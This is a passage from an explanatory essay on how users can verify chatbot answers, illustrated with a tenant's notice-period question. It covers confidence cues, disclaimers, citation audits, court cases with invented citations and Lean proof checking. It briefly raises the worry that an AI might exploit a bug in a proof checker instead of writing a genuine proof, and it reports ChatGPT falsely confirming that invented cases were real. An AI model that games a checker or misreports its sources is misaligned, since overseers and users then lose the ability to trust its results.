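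People were more sceptical of medical answers, whatever cue came with them. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence cues worked less well for medicine, but the difference in perceived accuracy between high- and low-confidence answers did not vary significantly by topic. People seem to have rated medical answers as less accurate whether they were right or wrong. This scepticism might lead someone to check a dose, but it wouldn't help her pick out the wrong one from a list.

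All these results come from ratings of a single screenshot. Participants had no decision to make and nothing to lose, and the researchers didn't measure whether a cue would make anyone check the answer. Labels might have larger effects on people who see them every day and learn whether they are accurate.

The researchers also interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29. Most preferred percentages to labels because numbers seemed more exact, although percentages led to the least trust in the experiment. They interpreted the number differently: some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had done the checking, saying "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

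Suppose the tenant's answer is labelled "85% confident". If she takes this as the chance that the answer is right, she has a 15% chance of losing $1,500 and should read her lease. If she thinks it means that 85% of the reply is accurate, she may assume that any mistake is minor. If she thinks the chatbot has already verified the answer, she will post her letter. A label such as "about 15 in 100 answers like this are wrong" might be harder to misread, though the experiment did not test one.

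### Warnings, highlights and answering first

A standing disclaimer, such as a reminder to verify important information, appears with every answer. Like chatbot A's 85%, it cannot show where the errors are, so at best it makes people more careful in general. They may also stop noticing it, as people do with frequent false alarms.

Another approach is to slow users down so that they think before accepting an answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported that "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance on AI. These are interface features that get people to think about a problem themselves, for instance by making them wait for the AI's advice or give their own answer first.

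*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. Its 400 participants answered difficult logic questions from the LSAT (the American law school admission test) and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then answered again. The researchers selected the logic advice so that it was right half the time. One group saw plain advice. The others saw advice with a reminder to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or without the final answer, so that they had to work it out from the reasoning.

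The software highlighted text according to the probability the model gave to each piece as it wrote. Text with a probability below about 37% was red, and text between 37% and 61% was pink. But a model can be uncertain about wording without being uncertain about the facts. If it could equally well have written "one month" or "a month", the software might highlight "one", even though both phrases give the same notice period.

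To measure reliance, the researchers looked only at cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. These are the results for the logic questions:

| Advice | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

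The ratio compares how often people followed right advice with how often they followed wrong advice. At 1, they are following both equally often.

Highlighting and leaving out the answer both made people reject more wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more right advice, though not to a statistically significant degree. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and with the jars none of the three did. Overall, Bo and colleagues found that these measures could reduce overreliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance, because people became warier of advice without getting much better at judging it.

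Even the disclaimer's success is uncertain. The researchers made 12 comparisons of this ratio across the two tasks, and the only significant one had a p-value of 0.04, so it could be due to chance. They had also asked participants not to consult outside sources, so people who read "Remember to verify this information" could only think harder about it. A disclaimer might do more for the tenant, who can check her lease.

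Advice raised overall accuracy on the logic questions from 36% to 46%. Accuracy would have reached 62% if people had always chosen correctly between their first answer and the advice. Their confidence also rose more when they wrongly followed or rejected advice than when they made the right decision.

Everyone in this experiment answered before seeing the advice, so we can't tell from it whether answering first helps. But answering first isn't enough, since people given plain advice still followed more than half of the wrong suggestions that differed from their own answers. They also rejected about a third of the right ones. If the tenant remembers something of her lease, she could write down "two months" before asking the chatbot, and would then be more likely to notice that its answer was different. If she has no idea, her first answer is only a guess, and she would learn little if the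 chatbot agreed with it.

### Friendly chatbots and a button for checking

A hedge can make people more cautious, but a conversational style can have the opposite effect. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try an AI health assistant that gave them false information. One of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Half of the versions of the assistant were more conversational, and people found these more credible, apparently because they made people less inclined to think of machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment.

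The experiment also varied what help people had with checking. Some had none, some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and others had a button that showed whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking the button was optional for some of these people and compulsory for the rest. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. When clicking was optional, nearly half did.

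People who choose to click may already be more suspicious than those who don't, so the optional button may have less effect than it appears to. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone had to use it. But all the information in the experiment was false, so Liao and Sundar could not test whether the button would also help people accept correct answers, and a button that made people distrust everything would have produced equally good results.

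Yazan (2026) also found that a warm style made people more likely to agree with a chatbot when it was wrong, even though they could search the web. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the answer. Some people checked regardless of the context, while others trusted the chatbot by default. An optional button for checking answers may therefore mostly help people who already check. A compulsory check would reach everyone, but it would also make people verify minor facts, such as the length of a film. It makes more sense for questions where mistakes have serious consequences, such as how much of a medicine to take or when to give notice on a flat.

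## Choosing a check that can catch the error

Some checks give the same result whether the answer is right or wrong. Steven Schwartz, one of the two lawyers fined in 2023, relied on such a check when he asked ChatGPT whether the cases it had invented were real. The *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023) describes what happened.

Schwartz, a lawyer whose client was suing the airline Avianca, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of "super search engine". He asked it to argue his side and later to "show me more cases", and it made cases up. Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find them. Schwartz had looked for one, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it either. At some point he asked ChatGPT "Is Varghese a real case", and it replied that its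 cases were real and that he could find them in the main legal databases. The clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was fake. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel ordered Schwartz, a colleague and their firm to pay $5,000.

ChatGPT might well have called the cases real whether or not they existed, so its reply was almost useless as a check. The failed search was a much better check, because a real federal appeals court decision should turn up somewhere. But a failed search is easy to explain away when the database is incomplete. Reading *Varghese* closely would also have helped, and a reader needs no legal training to notice that its story changes. It begins with Susan Varghese suing over the death of George Varghese, then turns to the claim of Anish Varghese, who had been denied a seat on an overbooked flight.

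Courts still see many filings of this kind. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*, which mostly covers decisions where a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

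The number of cases Charlotin logs is falling, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. He largely credits better models and tools, and he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered. But the database leaves out invented cases that nobody noticed, and invented cases are among the easiest mistakes to notice because the other side looks them up and finds nothing. The fall is therefore weak evidence about subtler errors, such as a chatbot misdescribing a real case.

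### Matching the check to the mistake

The table lists the main checks, roughly in order of what they demand. The costs are rough estimates for everyday questions like the tenant's.

| Check | Cost | Catches | Misses | How a failed check looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing with what she knows | Seconds | Clashes with familiar facts | Errors on unfamiliar subjects | The answer feels right |
| Asking the same model again | Under a minute | Guesses that change from chat to chat | Errors it makes every time | It repeats its answer |
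| Asking another model | A minute or two | Errors peculiar to one model | Errors that both models learned | The models agree |
| Searching the web | 2–10 minutes | Invented or outdated facts | Errors that sites copy from each other | Several pages agree |
| Reading the primary document | 10 minutes or more | Misreported terms | Rules outside the document | She misreads it and feels sure |
| Recomputing or running the output | Minutes to hours | Slips in arithmetic, code that crashes | A wrong method, inputs nobody tried | A plausible result |
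| Asking an expert | Half an hour to days, perhaps a fee | Errors she could not recognise | Facts she forgot to mention | Confident advice |

In every row, a check that misses the error looks much like one that works, so the user has to figure out beforehand which mistakes a check could reveal.

Comparing an answer with what one already knows takes almost no effort, but it works only on familiar subjects. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes asking Claude to summarise a paper about poetry workshops on environmental change. Claude replied that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study was not about memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth caught the mistake only because the paper was Illingworth's own.

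Asking the same model again in a new chat can expose a guess. If it gives three different dates for one event in three chats, at least two are wrong. If it gives the same date every time, the date may be right, or the model may have learned a wrong date well enough to repeat it consistently. Asking again in the same chat is a weaker check, because the model's earlier answer is part of the text it is continuing.

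Asking again can also lead a user to reject a right answer. In July 2026 a blogger asked Claude about the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, a couple of days after a mathematician had used Claude to disprove it. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and asked for a source (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026), presumably because the discovery was too recent for Claude's training data.

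A web search can find recent facts, but search engines now generate AI answers too. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor who cited a case that did not exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Someone who uses a web search to check a chatbot's answer may be reading another AI answer without realising it, so they need to open an actual page. Illingworth estimates that this takes about two minutes for a single figure, or ten with some background reading.

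A sound check can also miss an error because it was designed to catch a different one. Hicks, who writes for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that publishes American court records, matches different legal mistakes to different checks. The project's lookup tool can expose a case that doesn't exist, but finding out whether a real case supports the point takes a careful read. Even a careful reader may not learn that a later court overturned the decision unless she uses a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with each case. Only a lawyer who knows the client is likely to notice that an argument concedes too much.

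The fake *Varghese* decision shows why looking up a citation is not enough. It cites a real case, *In re Rimstat*, which a lookup would have found, but that case concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct and does not discuss the bankruptcy rule at issue.

The tenant's answer could also be wrong in more than one way. Suppose there is a 6% chance that her lease requires more than one month's notice, and a 2% chance that local law does, regardless of her lease. Reading the lease catches 95% of mistakes about the lease and none about the law. If she reads it and finds one month, there is about a 0.3% chance that she misread it, but still a 2% chance of a legal problem. Reading the lease again would prevent an average loss of $4 at best, which is what ten minutes of her time is worth. Checking a government housing page would take five minutes, worth $2, and if it caught 90% of mistakes about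 the law, it would prevent an average loss of about $27.

### When two sources share a mistake

A check is independent if it would not fail for the same reason as the answer it tests. Suppose two chatbots answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions and each gets 10 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, we should expect both to be wrong on about one question, since 10% of 10% is 1%. If both learned from the same outdated pages, they will share many more mistakes.

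| Questions both get wrong | Questions they agree on | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 1.2% |
| 5 | 90 | 5.6% |
| 8 | 96 | 8.3% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% |

Agreement between two chatbots cuts the chance of an error from 10% to about 1% if their mistakes are unrelated, but barely reduces it if they share eight out of ten mistakes. The chatbots that share the most mistakes also agree the most often, so a user who is impressed by how often two chatbots agree may be trusting the least useful pair.

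When a question has more than two possible answers, unrelated mistakes will usually differ, so agreement between independent sources is stronger evidence than it is when there are only two. If two sources give the same strange wrong answer, such as the same nonexistent court case, they probably got it from the same place.

Different chatbots learn from much of the same web text, and if both search the web, they may open the same page. Websites copy each other, and a chatbot may have written some of them. A friend may have got her answer from the same chatbot as the tenant. The lease is a better check because it is the document the chatbot's answer is about, and whoever wrote it probably didn't ask a chatbot about notice periods.

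An independent check can still be wrong. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article in which specialised legal research tools, which look up documents before answering, still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools are old now, but a lawyer who checked a chatbot's memo against a tool that was wrong a quarter of the time would get many false alarms and some false reassurance.

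### Answers that are hard to find and easy to check

A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check the finished grid in a minute or two. Some of the hardest problems in mathematics also have answers that are easier to check than to find.

The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps built from polynomials, which take each point in a space to another point. At every point, a number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes the space nearby. According to the conjecture, if this number is the same everywhere and isn't zero, another polynomial map can reverse the first one. No map can do that if the first one sends two points to the same place.

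In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find a map in three dimensions that breaks the conjecture. The mathematician Terence Tao writes it out in full in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends three different points to (−1/4, 0, 0):

- (0, 0, −1/4)
- (1, −3/2, 13/2)
- (−1, 3/2, 13/2)

A reader can check part of this by hand. The last coordinate of the result is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) it equals 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0, as it should be. The other coordinates take slightly longer and the determinant takes some algebra, but Tao calls the whole verification extremely quick.

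Finding the map was much harder. By Tao's count, the determinant of a map like this could have 1,299 terms besides the constant, all of which have to cancel. A general polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map. On the day of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz checked it with Isabelle, a program that verifies proofs (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

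Anyone who does the arithmetic can check the answer without knowing whether Claude is usually right about algebra. The check is this easy only because one example settles the question. A claim that no example exists can be far harder to check. If a chatbot tells the tenant that a clause in her lease allows one month's notice, she can look for the clause. But to confirm a reply that nothing in local law prevents her from leaving after a month, she would need to know all of the relevant law.

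### Letting a computer check every step

A long proof is harder to check than a counterexample, because one bad step can ruin it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people generally leave it to a computer.

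On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language. A person reading one line a second, without sleep, would need more than six months to finish it. The developers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and several separate checking programs had accepted the proof. One of these programs took less than half an hour, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

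They used several checkers because any one might contain a bug, which the others would hopefully not share (Breitner, 2026, *Riemann con leche*). The same reasoning applied to the two chatbots, but different people wrote these checkers in different programming languages, so they have less reason to share mistakes. The precaution mattered more in 2026 because AI had become very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that an AI might exploit one instead of writing a real proof. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. He also wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. His checker comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory.

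Adding more checkers won't catch a correct proof of the wrong statement, because all of them will accept it. A person still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the intended one. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the Xena blog, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. The post gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

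Nobody could prove that version, so someone would eventually find the mistake. Accidentally writing a statement that is too easy is worse, because the proof goes through and nothing seems wrong. Code can also prove something true but less important than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, the Xena post counts around 38 where the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader told only that "the proof is checked in Lean" could easily think so.

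For the Riemann hypothesis, this part was fairly easy. Mathlib already contained a statement that experts had vetted, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. It can be much harder for other theorems. To understand one recent computer-checked theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, a reader must read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most important ones.

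The tenant could make a similar mistake without any mathematics. Landlords and tenants often have different notice periods. If the chatbot has given her the landlord's period and she looks up a page about landlords, the page will match the answer even though the answer is wrong for her.

### Running code that AI has written

Programmers mostly check code by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers, mostly at American universities, described a programming task they had done with AI. In 52.8% of the accounts, the researcher reported running the code. Only 3% mentioned automated tests, which run a program on prepared inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, and 2% mentioned review by another person.

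These figures come from a 2025 survey and depend on what people chose to write about one task. The 3% may also be a little low, because O'Brien and colleagues counted phrases like "I tested the suggestion" as running the code unless the account clearly described a set of tests. Still, few of these researchers seem to have used the checks that professional software engineers rely on.

Running a program shows at once whether it crashes. This helps less when the program runs but gives a wrong number, because scientists often write code to find out something they don't yet know and may have no known answer to compare the result with. Even proper tests cover only the cases that somebody tries.

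Suppose a letting agency asks a chatbot for a program that adds one month to the date of a tenant's letter, and the program adds 30 days instead. An employee tries 10 April and gets 10 May, which is right. Any date in June, September or November would also give the right result, because those months have 30 days. The program is wrong in the other eight months. For 10 January, it gives 9 February. Four tests could all pass if they all used dates in 30-day months, whereas one test in each month would expose the error. A formal proof could cover every date, but someone would still have to decide what "one month" after 31 January means.

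O'Brien and colleagues also asked how confident people were in their own evaluation of the AI's output. Their confidence was not reliably related to the methods they reported using. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and their own ability to do the task alone. Someone may therefore feel that she has checked the code properly just because she trusts the tool or her own programming ability.

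### When the user cannot judge

Sometimes the user can't do any of this because she doesn't understand the lease, the program, or the page she has found, and she has to ask someone who does. If two advisers then disagree, she has to decide which to believe without being able to judge the question herself. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) describes five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between them. These work less well for judging a chatbot than for judging a person.

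A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's argument is sound, but she can watch how two experts handle each other's objections. If one keeps producing answers and the other has none, that is some evidence that the first is right. But a chatbot can produce a fluent answer to almost any objection and may also give up a correct position when challenged, so a debate between two chatbots would mostly show which one is better at arguing.

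The novice can also find out what other experts think. Goldman warns against just counting them, because ten followers who would repeat whatever their guru believes add nothing to the guru's own word. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting is often a bad idea but argues that the principle behind this warning doesn't always hold. If ten sensible people picked the guru, that might be some evidence for him. This is little reason to count chatbots that agree, because their developers select the text they learn from, but probably not for its accuracy about notice periods.

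Credentials are useful because they show that people who know the subject have assessed the adviser. A chatbot has test scores instead, but Magnus's doubt about testing a chatbot applies to these too, since a chatbot that passes a law exam may still invent a court case.

The chatbot does better on interests and biases. It has no money at stake, whereas the tenant's landlord gains if she pays an extra month's rent. But its answers can favour whatever the user seems to want. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT for an argument that the deadline had been paused, and it went on to supply cases on his side. So the tenant should ask how much notice she has to give, rather than whether she is right that one month is enough.

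That leaves the adviser's track record, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. She can't follow an astronomer's calculations, but she can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. She can check some chatbot answers the same way. If a chatbot explains how to change a camera setting, she will soon find out whether it was right. But she may never find out whether an answer about notice was right, because an easygoing landlord might let her leave early without mentioning that she still owed him rent.

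*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* is more pessimistic, and argues that novices who try to settle a disagreement by assessing the experts won't reliably reach a better justified judgment. If so, it is worth looking for a way to act without deciding who is right, and the tenant may have one. She can write to the letting agent with the day she plans to leave and ask him to confirm in writing that she will owe no rent after that. He could be wrong about the law, but she could show the landlord his answer if the landlord later asked for more.

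### A procedure for the tenant

1. List the ways the answer could be wrong. The tenant's lease might require more than one month, local law might override the lease, or the chatbot might have given her the period for landlords.
2. For each of these, choose the cheapest check that would come out differently if the answer were wrong. The notice clause covers the lease, and a government page for her area, in the part about tenants, covers the other two.
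3. Drop any check that probably shares a source with the answer. She can skip asking a second chatbot, and she should scroll past the AI summary above her search results.
4. Decide beforehand what will count as a pass. She needs to find a clause that gives a period for tenants. If she can't find one, the answer has not passed.
5. If the checks agree, and another would cost more than the loss it could prevent, act. If they conflict, or she can't understand the clause, she should ring a housing advice line with the lease in front of her and read the clause out before she posts the letter.

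## Checking an answer through its citations

A chatbot with web search may link to a government page under its answer, so the tenant doesn't have to find one herself. Citation support means that the cited source contains what the answer attributes to it. But a link can have good citation support and still lead her to the wrong notice period, so she needs to check more than citation support.

### Five steps for the tenant

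Suppose the chatbot tells her to give one month's notice and links to a page called "Ending your tenancy". (The rules in this example are invented.) She can ask five questions in order:

1. Does the link open? She clicks on it, which takes half a minute.
2. Is the source what the answer presents it as? She looks at the address and the heading. The page belongs to her region's housing department, not to a letting agent or another region. This takes a minute.
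3. Does it support the claim? She searches the page for "notice" and finds the sentence "A tenant must give at least one month's notice." This takes a minute and a half.
4. Is it reliable and current? The department should know the law, but the page is three years old. She looks for a newer one on the same site and learns that the period rose to two months in January. This takes two minutes.
5. Does it leave out something that changes the answer? She reads the rest of the page for exceptions, which takes two minutes, and then her lease, which takes ten.

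The chatbot's answer passes the first three steps and is still wrong. The link works, the page is official and the sentence is there. If she stopped checking at that point, she would post her letter and lose a month's rent.

Even if the page were up to date, she would need the fifth step. If she read only the sentence about one month, she could miss a note further down the page that a lease can set a longer period.

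Some invented figures illustrate how much each step reduces the risk of error. As before, the answer has an 8% chance of being wrong, with 6 percentage points from her lease and 2 from the law. Suppose that half a point of the legal risk comes from the chatbot misreporting its source or citing a bad one, one point from an outdated page, and half a point from an exception elsewhere on the page. Suppose also that each step catches every error it is meant to catch.

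| Steps | Minutes | Cost of her time | Average loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 | $1.20 | $7.50 |
| 4 | 2 | $0.80 | $15.00 |
| 5, rest of the page | 2 | $0.80 | $7.50 |
| 5, her lease | 10 | $4.00 | $90.00 |

Every step in the table is worth the time it takes, but the first three, which are probably what most people mean by checking a citation, prevent only a sixteenth of the total loss. That share depends on the question. If she had asked what a particular report found, nearly all the risk would be in the third step.

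### Links that fail and pages that mislead

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% of the links did not open. The researchers looked for each missing page in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, since an archived copy would show that the page had existed and later gone offline. They counted links with no archived copy as invented, and these made up between 3% and 13% of all links. Some of these pages may have existed, because the archive is incomplete. The systems date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

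The number of links in an AI report is a poor guide to how carefully it was researched. Google's "deep research" agent, which runs many searches and writes a long report, gave an average of 113 links per question, and about 13% of them, or roughly 15 per report, seemed to be invented. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per question and invented only 3.5% of them, though another 6.6% led to pages that had gone offline.

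Software can take over this first step. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether a link works and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify 10–20% of the links, often because a website blocked automated visits or required payment. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged as bad.

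If chatbot companies adopt tools like this, the tenant will learn less from a working link than she does now, because a model can replace a dead link with a live one that has little to do with the claim. For now, a dead link is a reason to search for the page by its title. If she can't find it, she should treat the answer as having no source, as would have been right with the invented court cases.

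A cited page that opens may itself have been written by AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran the pages cited by four AI search engines through a program that detects AI-written text, which classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes. An AI-written page can be accurate, but it is not much of an independent check. The tenant probably can't tell from the style, so she should look for who is responsible for the page. Even a name may not be enough, since Rao and colleagues mention reviews that a system from Perplexity, an AI search company, made up and attributed to real doctors.

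### How often the source supports the claim

Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reported in November that about one in nine factual claims in these summaries lacked support. The figure comes from Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, the researchers ran 55,393 popular searches, of which 7,583 produced a summary. They used a language model to split the summaries into single claims and compare each claim with the text of the pages that the summary cited. This gave them 98,020 results:

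| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Loosely supported | 4.4% |
| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to the 11.0%, allowing for rounding. One contradicted claim was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

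The true share could be lower than 11%. The researchers did not read pages on social media and video sites, and if those pages supported every claim they might have supported, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts and lists of school closings also changed before the researchers could save them, so some claims counted as errors were accurate when Google made them.

But other choices make the figure look better than what a user would experience. A claim passed if any of the cited pages supported it, and the typical summary cited eight, so a reader who opens one or two may not find the claim. Loosely supported claims also passed. For example, one summary gave the time when the 2026 Oscars would end, but its source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony. The tenant's outdated page would have caused the same kind of mistake. If loosely supported claims count as failures, the share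 of claims that fail rises to about 15%.

The software seems to have been accurate. Human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, and the other two were too favorable.

These results don't give the tenant an error rate for her own question, because about half the searches were about sport and she asked a chatbot, not Google. The share of claims that lacked support also varied by subject. It was about 5% for health and 23% for jobs and education, where school closings accounted for many of the unsupported claims.

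The unsupported claims were clustered in certain summaries. A summary contained about 13 claims on average, so if errors fell at random, only about 22% of summaries would have none, but 42% had none. Some of the clustering occurred because summaries on subjects like the weather had many errors at once. Still, a user who finds one unsupported claim in an answer has good reason to check the rest more carefully.

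Older audits found much worse results. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) traces the field back to a 2023 audit, which showed that a citation could look convincing without supporting the claim. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and judged all of them bad at citing news. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation in which 50% to 90% of statements lacked full support from sources.

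Some of the fall from those figures to 11% is probably progress, but the earlier study counted whole statements, while Xu and colleagues counted individual facts. A statement is not fully supported if any fact in it lacks support. At the rate Xu and colleagues found, about 30% of statements containing three facts would fail if the errors were unrelated.

### Reliable sources and missing facts

Data from Google's summaries suggest that the tenant shouldn't skip the third step, even when the source has a good name. Xu and colleagues scored websites from 0 to 1 using existing credibility ratings. The sites cited in the summaries averaged 0.73, compared with 0.65 for the ordinary results on the same page. But the quality of the sources was almost unrelated to whether they supported the claims, with a correlation of about 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

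The quality of sources also varies between chatbots. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* cites a 2026 study in which 71% to 86% of sources were credible, depending on the assistant and the topic. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) graded 1,517 references that nine chatbots gave in July 2025. They used five criteria, including how recent, relevant and authoritative each source was. References from ChatGPT and Claude averaged about 15.5 out of 20, and the lowest-scoring chatbot averaged 11.7. Qwen came second for authority but last for relevance, because it often cited reputable pages that didn't help much with the question.

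A credible site can also contain old pages. The tenant's outdated page came from the best possible publisher, so she has to check its date as well as who published it.

The fifth step is the hardest because she has to notice what is missing. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with food scientists, using a chatbot that answers questions from a database of facts taken from research papers. In one example, a user asked why spinach is good for gout. The software recognised gout but not spinach, so it never looked spinach up. Even if every fact it retrieved about gout had been accurate, the answer would have had no evidence about spinach.

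That gap is fairly easy to notice because the user knows she asked about spinach, but other gaps are harder to notice. Six people with experience in food science tried the researchers' tool for inspecting the evidence and used their own knowledge to recognise facts that the database lacked. They had no way to check for a fact that was missing from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

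The tenant doesn't know which exceptions the law contains, but she can look for words that often introduce one, such as "unless" or "if your tenancy began before". She also knows about her lease, which the chatbot didn't have.

### What citations do to people's judgment

A citation can influence someone who never opens it. In the main experiment of *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 308 people each answered eight hard trivia questions with help from a fictional AI that was wrong half the time. Some of its answers came alone, while others came with an explanation, three links, or both.

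| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or links, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while links increased acceptance only of right answers.

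Explanations did help people reject wrong answers when they contained a contradiction. One question asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The AI answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People accepted about 70% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83% when it was consistent. But only 3 of the 12 wrong explanations contained a contradiction.

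People caught the most wrong answers with links alone, but they accepted more right answers when they also had an explanation. If we take these percentages at face value, people would get more questions right with both than with links alone if the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Most current chatbots probably do better than that on everyday questions, so these results don't show that chatbots should give links without explanations.

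For *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers with no citation, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant.

ChatGPT wrote each answer before the researchers' software searched the web for related pages to cite, so the citations were not the sources of the answers. For 87 of the 197 people who saw citations, the software replaced the links with random ones from other participants' questions.

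Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that even random citations raised trust. In their analysis, adding a citation raised trust by about 0.39 points, but making it random lowered trust by about 0.27. The remaining 0.13 points could easily be due to chance. The evidence that relevant citations raised trust is stronger, and that increase is worrying because nobody had checked whether the cited pages supported the answers.

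Links made people more trusting in one experiment and more discerning in the other. These results are compatible, because a link reassures people who don't open it but also lets others open it and discover that the answer is wrong. Both effects appear in the trivia experiment. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding links raised people's rating of how well it had justified the answer from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, yet they accepted fewer of these answers.

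The links also differed. In the trivia experiment, they led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate even when the AI's answer was wrong, so someone who opened one could discover the mistake. Ding and colleagues let people check a citation by hovering over it to see the web address. Hovering could reveal that a link led to an unrelated site, but not that the answer was false. People who checked random citations this way trusted those answers no more than answers without citations.

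In the trivia experiment, people who opened a source still got most questions wrong when the AI was wrong. They answered these questions correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for people who had links but did not click. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so opening the links may have helped less than this difference suggests.

### How rarely people open the links

The more closely a study resembles ordinary use, the less people seem to look at sources:

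| Setting | What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
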